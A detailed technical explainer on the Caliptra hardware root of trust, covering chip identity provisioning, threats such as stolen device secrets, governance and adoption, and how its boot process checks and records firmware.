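The runtime firmware offers a service, the DICE Protection Environment, that derives and uses DICE identities for other parts of the chip, which never hold a private key. The leaf key can sign the chip's replies to a remote verifier.

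Caliptra uses the abbreviation FMC for "first mutable code", but since 2024 the DICE standard has used it for "first measured code", the code that runs directly after DICE, whether or not that code is mutable. The Open Compute Project, an industry body for data-centre hardware, notes that Caliptra's first measured code is its ROM.

### Certifying a chip in the factory

A verifier that starts from the vendor's root certificate can trust the rest of the chain only if the vendor certified the right IDevID key. The vendor certifies this key once, on the production line. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Subsystem Provisioning Guide* describes how test equipment moves a new chip through a series of states, from raw to testing to manufacturing to production. The chip records its state in fuses, so it can't return to an earlier state.

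The UDS goes into the fuses while the chip is in the manufacturing state. The chip can generate it with its own random number generator, or outside equipment can supply it. Outside equipment is riskier, and CHIPS Alliance asks vendors to consider whether it could load the same UDS into several chips or leak it. In one scheme Google describes, the manufacturer generates UDS values in advance and must destroy its copies after programming the chips.

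The test equipment then retrieves a certificate signing request from the chip. This file contains the IDevID public key and a signature made with the matching private key. The equipment forwards it to a hardware security module, a hardened device that protects the vendor's signing key, and the module issues the certificate.

In Caliptra 1.0, an attacker on the connection between the chip and the module can swap the certificate request for one with the attacker's own key. The swapped request has a valid signature, because the signature shows only that the requester has the private key, not that the key is inside a Caliptra chip. The vendor then certifies the attacker's key, and the attacker can pose as a genuine chip from any computer.

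Version 2.0 blocks this attack with a secret that the vendor shares between the chip and the security module. The ROM uses the secret to calculate an HMAC over the request, and the module checks the HMAC before signing. An attacker without the secret can't produce a valid HMAC for a different key. The defence depends on the vendor keeping the secret, since anyone who obtains it can forge requests again.

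Who issues the certificate depends on who the chip is built for. *Provisioning Flows for Caliptra Subsystem*, a set of slides by Trippel, Munjal and colleagues at Google and Microsoft, describes three arrangements. A company that designs chips for its own data centres runs the whole process and certifies the chips itself. A vendor that builds chips for one customer can ship them with a UDS but no certificate, and send the certificate requests separately for the customer to sign when the chips arrive. Only chips for the open market leave the factory with a certificate from the vendor.

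### A UDS stolen before delivery

Protecting the request doesn't help if somebody copies the UDS itself. A thief with the UDS can calculate the IDevID private key on an ordinary computer and use it to sign a false LDevID certificate. The thief can then build the rest of the chain using the hashes of genuine firmware. A service that releases a model's weights to any machine with a valid chain would send them to the thief.

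The vendor can't fix this by issuing a new identity. The IDevID key is derived from the UDS, which is stored in fuses, and the certificate doesn't expire until the end of 9999. CHIPS Alliance recommends that vendors run an online service that reports whether a certificate is still valid, but revoking the certificate leaves an honest owner with a chip that has no valid vendor identity. CHIPS Alliance acknowledges that "IDevID is not renewable" and has made it a design goal to depend on it less.

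Field entropy is the main defense against a stolen UDS. The owner burns fresh random bits into the chip after it arrives, and the chip derives a new LDevID at the next reset. A thief who has the UDS but not the new bits can't calculate the new LDevID key or any key below it.

This isn't enough on its own, because the thief still has the IDevID key and can sign a certificate for a made-up LDevID. The owner therefore has to record the chip's real LDevID on arrival and check every later key against that record. After that, CHIPS Alliance advises against accepting an IDevID signature as proof of a different LDevID unless the chip goes through the arrival process again.

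Recording the right LDevID is the difficult part, because the owner has to assume that a thief can also produce the IDevID signature that would confirm it. CHIPS Alliance requires an arrival process that a remote attacker can't interfere with and that checks more than IDevID. For example, the owner could read the key from the machine over a direct cable in their own building.

The Caliptra specification is inconsistent about how many times an owner can add entropy. All versions give a total of 32 bytes, but version 2.0 divides them into four 8-byte slots in one passage and two 16-byte slots in another. Version 2.1 of the text, from CHIPS Alliance, describes two 16-byte slots in both places. However, the fuse map in CHIPS Alliance's provisioning guide for release 2.1.1 of the Caliptra subsystem lists four 8-byte partitions. The fuse map is more concrete than the specification text, and it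 suggests that an owner can add entropy four times.

The slot size also affects security, because an owner may fill as few slots as they like. If they fill a single 8-byte slot, a thief with the UDS has 2⁶⁴ values to try and can test each one against the chip's public LDevID key without contacting the chip. Under Caliptra's threat model, any algorithm with less than 128 bits of security counts as providing none. By that standard, an owner should fill at least two 8-byte slots at once, which leaves room for only one more change.

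Field entropy also doesn't protect against someone who reads the fuses after the owner has programmed them, for instance when a faulty chip goes back to the vendor for repair. No general service exists for revoking LDevID certificates, so owners have to keep a list of the ones they accept. If every slot is full, a second-hand buyer can still use the chip but can't give it a fresh LDevID. An owner who never uses field entropy is no worse off than with IDevID alone.

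### Certificates from owners and tenants

An owner's private list of LDevIDs works for that owner's verifier. If the owner instead signs a certificate for each LDevID key, any verifier with the owner's root certificate can check the chip. The Open Compute Project has a draft specification for this, with contributors from AMD, NVIDIA, Google and Broadcom.

The draft gives several reasons for operators to issue their own certificates. A data centre with chips from many vendors can check them all against one root. If an attacker later steals a vendor's signing key, certificates that the operator has already issued stay trustworthy. The operator still relies on the vendor, but only when it issues the certificate.

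The request travels over SPDM (Security Protocol and Data Model), a standard protocol for asking a device for certificates and signed measurements. SPDM 1.3 has a command that asks a device for a certificate signing request, but that request has the same weakness as the one in Caliptra 1.0's factory process, because it is signed only with the key to be certified. Under the draft, the device puts the request in an envelope with a random number that the owner has just chosen, then signs the envelope with a key that already has a certificate.

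CHIPS Alliance's *In-field Provisioning and Management of SPDM Certificate Slots* applies this to Caliptra as follows:

1. The owner checks the chip using the vendor's certificates, which sit in a read-only slot.
2. The owner asks for a signing request for the LDevID key and sends a random number with it.
3. Caliptra's runtime firmware prepares the request, adds the random number and signs the envelope with the AliasRT key.
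4. The owner checks the envelope and signs a certificate for the LDevID key.
5. The owner installs this certificate in a slot of its own and asks for it by slot in later checks.

By the third step the ROM has erased the LDevID private key, so the runtime firmware can't use it to sign the request. The Open Compute Project draft lets such devices fill the request's signature with zeroes, since the envelope has its own signature.

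The envelope stops an outsider from swapping the request, but someone who has stolen the UDS can forge the envelope and the whole certificate chain from IDevID to the AliasRT key. The owner therefore still needs independent evidence that the first response comes from the right machine.

Certificate installation also needs protection. According to CHIPS Alliance, if anyone could install a certificate, an attacker could add an unauthorised one, overwrite a legitimate one, or rewrite the slot until the flash memory wears out. Caliptra therefore has separate credentials for the vendor, the owner and the tenant (a customer who rents the machine).

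A tenant can sign a certificate for the AliasFMC key instead of LDevID. The certificate then works only while the chip has the same FMC, settings and owner key as when the tenant issued it. Changing any of them gives the chip a new AliasFMC key that doesn't match the certificate, which the Open Compute Project calls deactivation. The tenant learns of the change without comparing hashes, but it also has to issue a new certificate after every legitimate FMC update. The Open Compute Project warns that deactivation isn't permanent. If someone reinstalls the old firmware, the old key comes back and the certificate works again, so a tenant that wants to rule out a vulnerable release has to revoke the certificate separately.

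Engineers from Google and AMD were scheduled to present this work at the Open Compute Project's summit in October 2026. In their abstract, published by CHIPS Alliance (2026), they describe the commands as custom extensions to SPDM for now and expect them to join the standard in version 1.5.

### Refreshing an identity without new fuses

Owner certificates don't remove the limit on field entropy, because each new LDevID uses up fuses. OpenTitan doesn't tie ownership changes to a small number of slots. According to OpenTitan's *Device Attestation*, the chip generates a new owner identity whenever its owner changes, and either the manufacturer's identity or the new owner's certificate authority can endorse it.

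Emre Karabulut and Vishal Mhatre of Microsoft were scheduled to present a refresh mechanism for Caliptra at the same October summit. Their abstract describes a chip that derives new identities from its internal secrets and binds them with a "wrapper key". The chip can then regenerate its certificate chain without needing many fuses, and each new identity is cryptographically isolated from the others.

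Whether this would help after a theft of the UDS depends on the wrapper key, and the abstract doesn't specify where the chip keeps it. If a thief could calculate that key from the UDS, they could also calculate every refreshed identity. If the key comes from randomness that the chip generated after delivery, it would serve the same purpose as field entropy, but an owner could repeat the process many more times. Either way, someone would have to certify the new identity after each refresh and confirm again which chip it belonged to.

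## The Caliptra project: purpose, scope and adoption

Caliptra is a design that manufacturers build into their own processors, such as GPUs or drive controllers, rather than a separate chip that a server maker can buy and solder to a board. The project publishes a specification, the hardware design, the boot ROM code and the firmware that runs afterwards. The hardware design is written in register-transfer level (RTL) code, which describes what a circuit does on each clock cycle. Software tools turn the RTL into a network of logic gates.

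The finished block is a small computer inside the larger chip, with its own processor, memory and cryptographic circuits. According to CHIPS Alliance, it takes up about a quarter of a square millimetre in a modern manufacturing process. At 400 MHz, it boots and generates its DICE certificates in less than 200 milliseconds. Its processor then idles until another part of the chip sends a request.

Chip makers joining the project commonly ask about silicon area, according to *Caliptra 2.1* (Bryankel, 2025), a post on Microsoft's Azure blog. The complete design has 1,640,145 gates, about 62% of them for cryptography and key storage. *Azure Secure Hardware Architecture* (Kelly, 2025) lists 521,368 gates for the post-quantum cryptography engine alone, more than four times as many as for the main processor.

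### Origin and governance

The Open Compute Project introduced Caliptra in October 2022 together with AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA. The first public version was 0.5. According to the announcement, roots of trust had inconsistent security properties from one chip to the next, and the industry had compensated with separate roots of trust on the motherboard. Slides from the 2023 Hot Chips chip-design conference call this variety a "massive drain" on operations and note that cloud customers can see device measurements, so the inconsistency is visible to them too.

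SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry newsletter, spoke to engineers at the launch and reported a more commercial origin for Caliptra. It said Microsoft and Google each wanted a different root of trust in their own and their suppliers' chips. AMD received both requests and tried to get its customers to agree on one root of trust.

Caliptra joined the CHIPS Alliance, a Linux Foundation project for open chip design, in December 2022. The alliance took charge of the RTL, tests and firmware, while the Open Compute Project continued to host the specification (CHIPS Alliance, 2022).

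The four founding companies make up the technical committee. According to slides from CHIPS Alliance, it decides major technical questions by a three-quarters vote and also controls governance and the licensing of the Caliptra trademark. If each founder has one vote, any three can overrule the fourth and any two can block a change. Outsiders can attend the weekly meetings and can contribute code after signing an agreement.

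The code is under the Apache 2.0 licence, so a company may legally copy and change it, but the founders want manufacturers to use it unmodified. At the launch, Bryan Kelly of Microsoft said that good security technologies tend to weaken as managers find other things to put inside the secure boundary. SemiAnalysis reported that the project would not allow proprietary forks of the firmware. The trademark gives the founders some power to enforce this. According to Keysight's *Caliptra Audits for OCP S.A.F.E. and CRA Readiness*, a product has to complete a trademark audit before its manufacturer can claim that it uses Caliptra. A company can still change the code and use it under another name.

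### Versions and scope

| Version | Main additions |
|---|---|
| 1.0 (March 2024) | Identity, measurement and attestation |
| 1.1 | Faster signature checks in hardware |
| 1.2 | Checking other firmware on the chip against a signed list |
| 2.0 (July 2025) | An optional subsystem for update and recovery, and post-quantum signatures |
| 2.1 (October 2025) | Key management for self-encrypting drives, and post-quantum key exchange |
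| 2.2 (in development) | USB as a way of loading firmware at startup |

The biggest change came in version 2.0, which added a subsystem with the update and recovery functions that the core lacks, along with controllers for the fuses and the chip's lifecycle states. The subsystem also includes a second processor for the manufacturer's own firmware, so manufacturers can add features without changing the shared code. They can still use the Caliptra core without the subsystem, but the boot process is different.

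The main addition in Caliptra 2.1 is OCP L.O.C.K., a drive-key system that matters more to storage than to accelerators. Microsoft developed it with Google, Samsung, Kioxia and Solidigm (CHIPS Alliance, 2025).

Version 2.2 had not been released by May 2026, when CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra releases* listed 2.1 as the newest version. In August, CHIPS Alliance previewed conference talks on 2.2's USB interface and its wider testing programme, but the preview didn't include a release announcement. Once a chip has started, control of the new USB hardware can pass from Caliptra to another microcontroller, which can use it to manage the device.

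The project numbers the RTL, ROM and firmware separately because a manufacturer can update only the firmware after making a chip. For example, version 1.2 firmware runs on chips with 1.0 hardware and ROM. But one 1.2 feature, which lets the owner fetch the certificate request for the chip's factory identity later on, needs the 1.2 ROM, so chips with the older ROM can never have it.

The Caliptra specification covers data-centre CPUs, GPUs, network cards and solid-state drives, and version 2.0 extends it to hard disks, memory modules and power supplies. Devices that handle users' unencrypted data have critical priority, with CPUs listed first and accelerators among the other examples.

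CHIPS Alliance leaves a good deal to the manufacturer:

- fitting the design to a foundry's process
- physical countermeasures in the chip's layout
- analogue circuits
- testing and initialisation after manufacture
- security certification

Secure operations in the factory are out of scope too, although the whole identity chain depends on them.

### Which chips contain it

Companies that support Caliptra are much easier to find than chips that contain it. The specification describes Caliptra as a "committed intercept" for Google's and Microsoft's own cloud chips and for AMD's server chips. An intercept is the point at which a feature is due to enter a product line, so this is a statement of plans, and it gives no chip names or dates. It doesn't include NVIDIA, although NVIDIA is a founder of the project.

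Those plans seem to have taken longer than the founders hoped. In 2022, SemiAnalysis reported that Google and Microsoft aimed to have Caliptra in their own chips in 2024, with AMD soon after. By April 2024, the first chips were due on the market in 2026, according to *Chip Giants Finalize Specs Baking Security Into Silicon* (Shah, 2024). Google's Andrés Lagar-Cavilla told Shah that the company was building Caliptra into its own chips and working with suppliers to get it into their CPUs, GPUs and other parts.

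SemiAnalysis also expected Microsoft and Google to require Caliptra in the compute, networking and storage chips they buy. That requirement would give suppliers a strong reason to adopt it, whatever they think of open hardware.

More recently, Bryankel wrote of "broad adoption" in October 2025. Mains (2026), then the alliance's executive director, claimed widespread adoption in chips for cloud computing, memory and storage in *CHIPS Alliance 2025*. Neither named a product.

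Axiado does name products, the AX3000 and AX2000, which are on sale. They are control chips for servers, not accelerators. The company has demonstrated its design using Caliptra to manage DICE identities and answer attestation requests. But customers can also configure the design to bypass Caliptra and take measurements with Axiado's own root of trust, so a chip that contains Caliptra may not use it for measurement.

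For AI accelerators the public evidence is weaker:

- **AMD Instinct MI400.** AMD (2026) advertises "advanced security" for this series of GPUs, which it launched in July. Jon Peddie Research lists a silicon root of trust and support for SPDM among the features of one model, the MI455X. That description fits Caliptra, but it would also fit a root of trust that AMD designed alone. The same goes for AMD's Venice server CPU, which has post-quantum cryptography in its root of trust according to ITdaily's *AMD Epyc Venice*.
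- **Microsoft Maia 200.** Microsoft's *Maia 200* presents the chip as an accelerator for running models cheaply. It's a plausible candidate because Microsoft has committed to Caliptra for its own cloud silicon, but a general commitment doesn't show what is in this chip.
- **NVIDIA Vera Rubin.** NVIDIA (2026) announced in March that seven chips for this platform were in full production. NVIDIA helped to found Caliptra, but a company can work on a shared design and still ship its own, as NVIDIA did with the security processor in the H100.

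This evidence doesn't establish whether any of these accelerators contains Caliptra. The trademark rule may delay public confirmation, since a manufacturer can't advertise Caliptra until it has completed the audit.

A slide in Kelly's 2025 Microsoft presentation describes the Azure Integrated HSM, a security chip that protects customers' cryptographic keys, as deployed in all new Azure servers that year. The presentation covers Caliptra separately, so this claim does not show how widely Caliptra is deployed.

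### Intel's position

Intel wasn't among the founders. In April 2024, Shah called Intel the big name missing from the group and wrote that it was promoting its own on-chip security technology instead.

Intel belongs to the CHIPS Alliance, but its membership is little evidence of whether it supports Caliptra. Federowicz reported in *Intel Joins The CHIPS Alliance To Promote AIB As An Open Standard* that Intel joined to promote the Advanced Interface Bus, a way of connecting several pieces of silicon in one package.

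Intel now shows signs of more interest in Caliptra. The programme for the Open Compute Project's October 2026 summit listed Intel's Dirk Blevins on a panel about running AI outside large data centres, and CHIPS Alliance included the panel among its Caliptra-related sessions. However, Caliptra was only one of several technologies on the panel's agenda, and taking part does not show that Intel will put the design in a processor. Intel also has no seat on the founders' technical committee.

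### Can a buyer check an open design?

Caliptra's supporters argue that customers have better reason to trust an open root of trust than a closed one because anyone can inspect the design, shared review finds more flaws, and one good design can replace many of varying quality.

The first premise is true of the published design. Anyone can read the RTL, ROM code and firmware, run the tests, and use the coverage reports to see what the tests missed. Bryankel goes further and says that openness and outside review together allow independent verification of the security claims "made by the hardware". But outsiders can verify only the source code this way, not the chip a buyer receives.

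The manufacturer turns the RTL into gates, arranges them on the silicon and connects its own memory, fuses and source of random noise. A foundry then makes the chip. The buyer has no practical way to confirm that the circuits inside the package match the RTL.

Attestation would not expose a manufacturer that altered the ROM to report false hashes. The manufacturer would still certify the chip's identity key, so a verifier would see a healthy Caliptra chip.

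An honest manufacturer can also accidentally undermine a correct design. If a chip generates its own Unique Device Secret (UDS), the randomness comes from the manufacturer's noise source. If that circuit is poor, an attacker may be able to guess the secret even though the published code is correct.

Physical attacks raise a similar difficulty. In its 2022 announcement, Microsoft cited the growth of edge computing, which places machines outside guarded data centres, as a reason for stronger physical security and more transparency. Caliptra's RTL includes some defences against attackers who measure power use or timing, but how well they work depends partly on the chip layout, which the manufacturer designs and doesn't have to publish.

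The reply is that a closed root of trust has all of these problems too, and buyers also can't read its design. This seems right, though it doesn't remove the problems. With Caliptra, a buyer still has to trust the manufacturer and the foundry to have built the design faithfully, but can check the design itself.

### Does shared review find more flaws?

In the best-documented early review, Microsoft paid the security firm NCC Group to examine the ROM, FMC and runtime firmware of version 0.9 in August and September 2023. Among other things, the reviewers tried to bypass the firmware checks, looked for ways to drop a measurement undetected, and assessed the code's defences against fault injection. NCC Group's *Public Report* (2023) records 26 vulnerabilities, which the Caliptra team addressed before publication.

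Finding 26 vulnerabilities before version 1.0 was clearly useful, but it's weaker evidence for the value of openness, because Microsoft could have paid for the same review of a closed design. The hardware wasn't explicitly in scope, although the reviewers consulted the RTL when they needed to. The project's openness was also limited. According to NCC Group, the reviewers had to work from an older version of the standard for the DICE Protection Environment, one of Caliptra's main services, because the latest draft was available only to members of the Trusted Computing Group.

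Openness makes a clearer difference to researchers who haven't been hired to review the code. MacDonald and colleagues could use their AI agents to examine Caliptra's code without asking permission or signing a confidentiality agreement. Attackers can do the same, so the benefit depends on defenders finding and fixing flaws first.

Companies that share a design can also share the cost of testing it. For version 2.2, engineers from Google, Microsoft and the non-profit lowRISC have extended the tests for individual blocks, including the encryption engine and the main processor. Outside firms carry out formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to check that a circuit has certain properties.

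NCC Group's review was part of OCP S.A.F.E. (Security Appraisal Framework and Enablement), a programme that the Open Compute Project launched in 2023 for independent reviews of device firmware. NCC Group helped to design it and is one of its approved reviewers. Kondziela, Dragusin and Anderson (2025), in *OCP S.A.F.E. How-to*, describe the process from the reviewer's side:

1. The vendor and reviewer agree on a threat model, and the vendor hands over documents and access to its engineers.
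2. The reviewer examines the product under one or more scopes. Scope 1 looks for flaws that compromise a single component, Scope 2 covers how components interact, and Scope 3 covers resistance to physical attack.
3. The vendor receives a detailed report, fixes what it can, and asks for a retest.
4. If the vendor requests it, the reviewer writes a short report for publication. The vendor has to publish this to claim S.A.F.E. endorsement.

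Each scope builds on the ones before it. Scope 3 can involve hands-on attacks, and in one recent review, the reviewers quickly showed that fault injection could plausibly bypass a device's secure boot.

A S.A.F.E. review does not produce a pass or fail result. The vendor can publish the report with problems still open or keep it private. A buyer can therefore infer very little from a missing report, but a published one shows that a qualified outsider examined a particular product running particular firmware. New firmware needs a follow-up review, which concentrates on the changes.

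Buyers should also check what the reviewer examined. CHIPS Alliance describes Caliptra's RTL, ROM and firmware as S.A.F.E.-audited, but an audit of the shared code doesn't cover a manufacturer's layout, fuses or noise source. Keysight says many manufacturers combine their trademark audit with a S.A.F.E. assessment of their own product. A Scope 3 review of a finished chip would come closest to resolving the doubts about fabrication, but it would test samples, not the chip in the buyer's server.

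### One design in place of many

The third premise does not yet fully hold. Even if every manufacturer adopted Caliptra, operators would have chips on versions 1.x, 2.0 and 2.1 at the same time, with different manufacturers' firmware running beside the shared code. Some would also have a separate root of trust on the board.

The main objection is that a flaw in a shared design affects every product that uses it. The firmware has already had such a flaw. OSV's *CVE-2026-11835* (2026), an entry in a public vulnerability database, lists a flaw introduced in version 2.1.0 and fixed in 2.1.1. Every product using the affected code would have needed the update.

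To illustrate the trade-off with invented numbers, suppose a server has five kinds of chip, each with a different root of trust, and each design has an independent 10% chance of containing an exploitable flaw. The chance that at least one is exploitable is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%, and the chance that all five are is 1 in 100,000. If the chips instead share one design with the same 10% chance of a flaw, the chance that at least one is exploitable falls to 10%, but the chance that all five are rises to 10%.

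Whether shared or separate designs are riskier depends on the attacker's aim. Someone trying to steal a model's weights may need only one weak component, so fewer separate designs would help the defender. But a shared design could help an attacker disrupt several cloud companies at once, because they could all have the same flaw.

Microsoft's Bryankel replies that a consistent baseline lets companies target their investment in hardening, with further layers of defence on top. In the example, if shared review cut the chance of a flaw from 10% to 2%, the common design would look much better, though a simultaneous failure would still be far more likely than with five separate designs.

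Shared firmware also helps here because one fix can serve every manufacturer. CHIPS Alliance notes that Caliptra can assign its own CVE numbers, the standard identifiers for vulnerabilities, which makes it easier for manufacturers to track a flaw and warn their customers. Neither helps with a flaw in the ROM or RTL of existing chips. Operators who want protection against that need a second root of trust with a different design, which means maintaining two designs again.

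## How a chip with Caliptra boots and records its firmware

Caliptra always checks its own firmware before running it. Its role in checking and recording the rest of the chip's firmware depends on how the manufacturer has integrated Caliptra. In passive mode, the only mode in the 1.x versions, Caliptra records the measurements that the chip's own boot code sends. In subsystem mode, introduced in version 2.0, Caliptra also checks the chip's firmware against a signed list and keeps the chip's security controller from starting until the check succeeds.

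### The hardware

Caliptra's processor is a VeeR EL2, a small 32-bit core that uses the open RISC-V instruction set. It has 256 KiB of memory for instructions and 256 KiB for data, according to CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Hardware Specification*. No other part of the chip runs code on this processor, so an attacker who takes over the chip's main firmware doesn't automatically control Caliptra.

The key vault holds secrets in numbered slots, and firmware can use them but not read them. To sign a certificate, the ROM gives the signing circuit the data and a slot number, and gets back only the signature. To derive a key, it likewise specifies one slot to read from and another for the result. An attacker who finds a bug in the firmware may be able to make the circuits sign false statements, but can't copy the key and use it on another computer.

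A dedicated block holds the 32 measurement registers, each 384 bits wide. The ROM locks the important ones at every reset so that later firmware can't clear them.

Other parts of the chip send commands and firmware to Caliptra through the mailbox, a 256 KiB buffer. The sender takes a lock, then writes a command code, the length of the data and the data, and finally sets a register to signal Caliptra to start. The chip's internal bus labels each request with the component that sent it, so the hardware can ignore any component that doesn't hold the lock. In CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Runtime Firmware v2.0.1*, the same labels also determine permissions. Caliptra's signed firmware names one component that may request certificates for leaf keys, and the others can get only certificate signing requests.

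Caliptra responds differently to cold, warm and update resets. A cold reset is a full restart, and Caliptra derives all its keys again. In a warm reset, the power stays on, and Caliptra keeps its keys and firmware. An update reset restarts only Caliptra's processor so that it can load new firmware while the rest of the chip keeps working.

### Passive mode

In passive mode, the chip's own boot ROM is in charge. CHIPS Alliance describes the sequence as follows:

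1. The power-on logic starts the chip's boot ROM and Caliptra's ROM.
2. Caliptra's ROM derives its first identity keys and signals that it is ready.
3. The chip's ROM fetches the first piece of firmware. If this is Caliptra's firmware, the chip's ROM puts it in the mailbox, and Caliptra's ROM authenticates, measures and starts it.
4. If the first piece is the chip's own firmware, the chip's ROM hashes it, sends the hash to Caliptra and then runs it.
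5. Each later stage authenticates and hashes the next one, and sends the hash to Caliptra before running it. Caliptra's firmware is the exception, because Caliptra's ROM always measures that itself.
6. Once Caliptra's runtime firmware has started, it can sign certificates that contain the collected measurements.

In this sequence, Caliptra receives only a hash of the chip's firmware, and it cannot stop the chip from running anything. If an attacker replaces the chip's second stage, the first stage may well reject it, but that check is part of the manufacturer's own secure boot, not Caliptra.

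The record is also accurate only if the code that sends the hashes sends the right ones. The chip's ROM could send the hash of genuine firmware and then run something else. Since the ROM can't change after manufacture, that would take a design mistake or a dishonest manufacturer. A later stage could send a false hash too, but its own hash is recorded before it runs.

In passive mode, the manufacturer can also choose to have Caliptra check firmware images against a manifest, a signed list of up to 127 firmware hashes. The chip gives Caliptra the manifest and then queries it about each image, and Caliptra reports whether the image is on the list. This is a useful addition to the manufacturer's own signature checks, but the chip can omit the manifest or ignore the result. CHIPS Alliance says Caliptra 1.x "is not capable of providing any enforcement" for the chip's firmware.

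### Subsystem mode

The subsystem's second processor, which runs the manufacturer's own firmware, is called the manufacturer control unit (MCU). The MCU's ROM does much of the work that the chip's own boot ROM does in passive mode. The boot sequence below combines the main specification with CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Manufacturer Control Unit (MCU) Firmware and SDK*:

1. The MCU's ROM brings Caliptra out of reset and copies the non-secret fuse values into Caliptra's registers. Caliptra's hardware reads the secret fuses itself.
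2. Caliptra's ROM signals that it is ready for firmware. Another component on the board, usually the BMC, sends the image over a serial bus called I3C, in pieces of up to 256 bytes. Caliptra's ROM checks the firmware and starts it.
3. The BMC sends the manifest of hashes for the rest of the chip. Caliptra authenticates the manifest and measures it.
4. The BMC sends the MCU's firmware. Caliptra writes it into the MCU's memory, hashes it there and compares the hash with the one in the manifest.
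5. If the hashes match, Caliptra sets an execute bit, and the MCU starts its new firmware.
6. The MCU fetches the remaining firmware for the chip. Caliptra checks each image against the manifest before authorising it.

A chip that boots this way doesn't need its own flash memory, but it depends on the BMC, which is one of the more likely places for an attacker to be. Caliptra will reject any altered firmware an attacker sends from there, but the attacker can still prevent the chip from finishing its boot by sending nothing.

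In the fourth step, only Caliptra can access the memory that holds the MCU's new firmware until Caliptra sets the execute bit, so nothing else can change the code after Caliptra has hashed it.

Enforcement is less certain for the other processors on the chip. CHIPS Alliance says the chip must not run an image until Caliptra has authorised it, but the manufacturer has to build the mechanism that enforces this. Caliptra can switch on a signal wire for each image it authorises. If the designer connects that wire to the processor's start logic, the processor can't run unauthorised code. If the MCU's firmware instead reads the authorisation result and starts the processor itself, enforcement depends on that firmware behaving correctly.

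| Code | Passive mode | Subsystem mode |
|---|---|---|
| Caliptra's own firmware | Caliptra checks it and refuses bad code | Caliptra checks it and refuses bad code |
| MCU firmware | Not present | Caliptra checks it and refuses bad code |
| The chip's other firmware | Caliptra records the hash it receives | Caliptra checks it, and the chip's design has to enforce the result |
| The boot ROM outside Caliptra | Caliptra doesn't check it | Caliptra records a hash but doesn't check it |

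The last row means that in subsystem mode a customer has to trust the MCU's ROM as well as Caliptra. The ROM sends Caliptra a measurement of itself, so a faulty ROM could report a false one. The ROM also supplies the hash of the owner's public key, and Caliptra checks the owner's signature against whatever hash it receives.

The MCU's ROM has some defences against other parts of the chip. For example, it checks the hashes of the debug-unlock keys, which it copies from the fuses into ordinary registers. Another component could overwrite those registers before the ROM locks them, so according to CHIPS Alliance, the ROM must lock them, then compare them with the fuses and halt if anything differs.

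### The limit of eight measurements

A chip may need to run some code or apply some settings before Caliptra's runtime firmware is available. CHIPS Alliance's examples are patches stored in fuses and clock setup. The chip must report any such code or settings that affect security, and the ROM can store at most eight measurements. When the runtime firmware starts, it adds the stored measurements to those it uses to derive leaf keys.

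If the chip sends a ninth measurement, the ROM stops with a fatal error. If the ROM ignored the extra measurement instead, Caliptra would later sign an eight-entry record that looked complete. An attacker who could make the chip report eight harmless items first could then hide everything that came after them.

Attestation therefore has to stay off until the next cold reset. The ROM's fatal error helps ensure this by clearing the key vault, which removes the keys Caliptra would need to sign anything. Caliptra can't derive them again without the Unique Device Secret (UDS), which the hardware makes available only during a cold reset. A warm reset would also leave loaded firmware in place, so whatever the unrecorded code changed might still be there.

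Caliptra's runtime firmware has a command that disables attestation by replacing the firmware's CDI with zeroes and deriving a new key from them. CHIPS Alliance intends this for chips that must keep booting so that engineers can find out what went wrong. The chip still produces signatures, but no verifier should accept them, because the certificates no longer lead back to the manufacturer. The runtime firmware also disables attestation automatically if a reset interrupts it during an operation, since its records may be corrupt.

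Designers can usually avoid the limit by loading Caliptra's firmware early. The runtime firmware then takes further measurements. It can track 32 sets of measurements, called contexts, at a time, and by default it reserves 16 of them for the most privileged component. Caliptra's own startup uses up to ten of those 16, eight of them for the measurements the ROM stored.

### How the ROM checks Caliptra's firmware

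The same checks apply in both modes. CHIPS Alliance lists twelve, which fall into four steps:

1. **Keys against fuses.** The firmware arrives with the public keys needed to check it. The ROM hashes the vendor's list of approved keys and compares the result with the fuses. It then confirms that the key in use is on the list and that nobody has revoked it. If the chip has a hash for the owner's keys, the ROM compares those as well.
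2. **Signatures.** The ROM checks the vendor's and the owner's signatures on the firmware's header. In version 2.x each of them signs twice, once with an elliptic-curve key and once with a post-quantum key, and all four signatures must be valid.
3. **Image hashes.** The ROM hashes the table of contents, the first mutable code (FMC) and the runtime firmware, and compares the results with the hashes that the signatures cover.
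4. **Version counter.** The ROM refuses the firmware if its security version number (SVN) is lower than the counter in the fuses.

The order matters because the SVN is in the table of contents, and the ROM can rely on it only after the earlier steps have shown that the table is genuine.

The vendor's list has four elliptic-curve keys and can also contain keys for a post-quantum signature scheme, either four for ML-DSA or 32 for LMS. One 384-bit hash in the fuses covers the whole list.

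When a chip's fuses are blank, the ROM has no vendor hash to compare, so it skips the comparison and the version check. Engineers need this during early development, but it would be dangerous in a data centre. The chip's AliasFMC certificate has a flag marking the chip as not configured, and a verifier should reject it.

### What the owner's signature adds

The owner's signature shows that the company operating the machine has approved this release. For example, a cloud company might wait to sign a new release until it has tested it, and until then neither an administrator nor an intruder can install it on the company's chips.

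The second signature also helps if someone steals the vendor's signing keys. The thief can produce firmware with valid vendor signatures, but a chip that stores the owner's key hash won't run it without the owner's signature, so the thief would need to steal the owner's keys too.

This protection works only if the chip has a hash of the owner's keys. Without one, Caliptra's ROM accepts whatever owner key arrives with the firmware, so an attacker who has a vendor-signed release could add a signature made with their own key. The chip would run the firmware, but it would also put the hash of the attacker's key in the AliasFMC certificate. A verifier that compares this hash with the real owner's can still detect the substitution. Caliptra keeps the same owner key until the next cold reset, so nobody can change it during an update.

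The hash covers a list of keys, so an owner can switch to another key on the list without changing the chip. If the machine is sold, the buyer needs a new hash. Fuses are poorly suited to values that change, so CHIPS Alliance has designed Device Ownership Transfer, which keeps the current owner's key hash in an ordinary file and protects that file with an HMAC under a key that the chip derives. When the file is in its locked state, the hash it contains takes precedence over the one in the fuses.

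The vendor may choose not to sign the manifest, which lists hashes for the chip's other firmware, but Caliptra always requires the owner to sign it.

### The measurement registers

| Register | Extended by | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | ROM | Current FMC and settings |
| 1 | ROM | Cumulative record of the FMC and settings |
| 2 | FMC | Current runtime firmware and its manifest |
| 3 | FMC | Cumulative record of the runtime firmware and its manifest |
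| 4 to 30 | Runtime firmware | Whatever the rest of the chip asks it to record |
| 31 | ROM and runtime firmware | Cumulative record of measurements that the chip has sent with the "stash" command |

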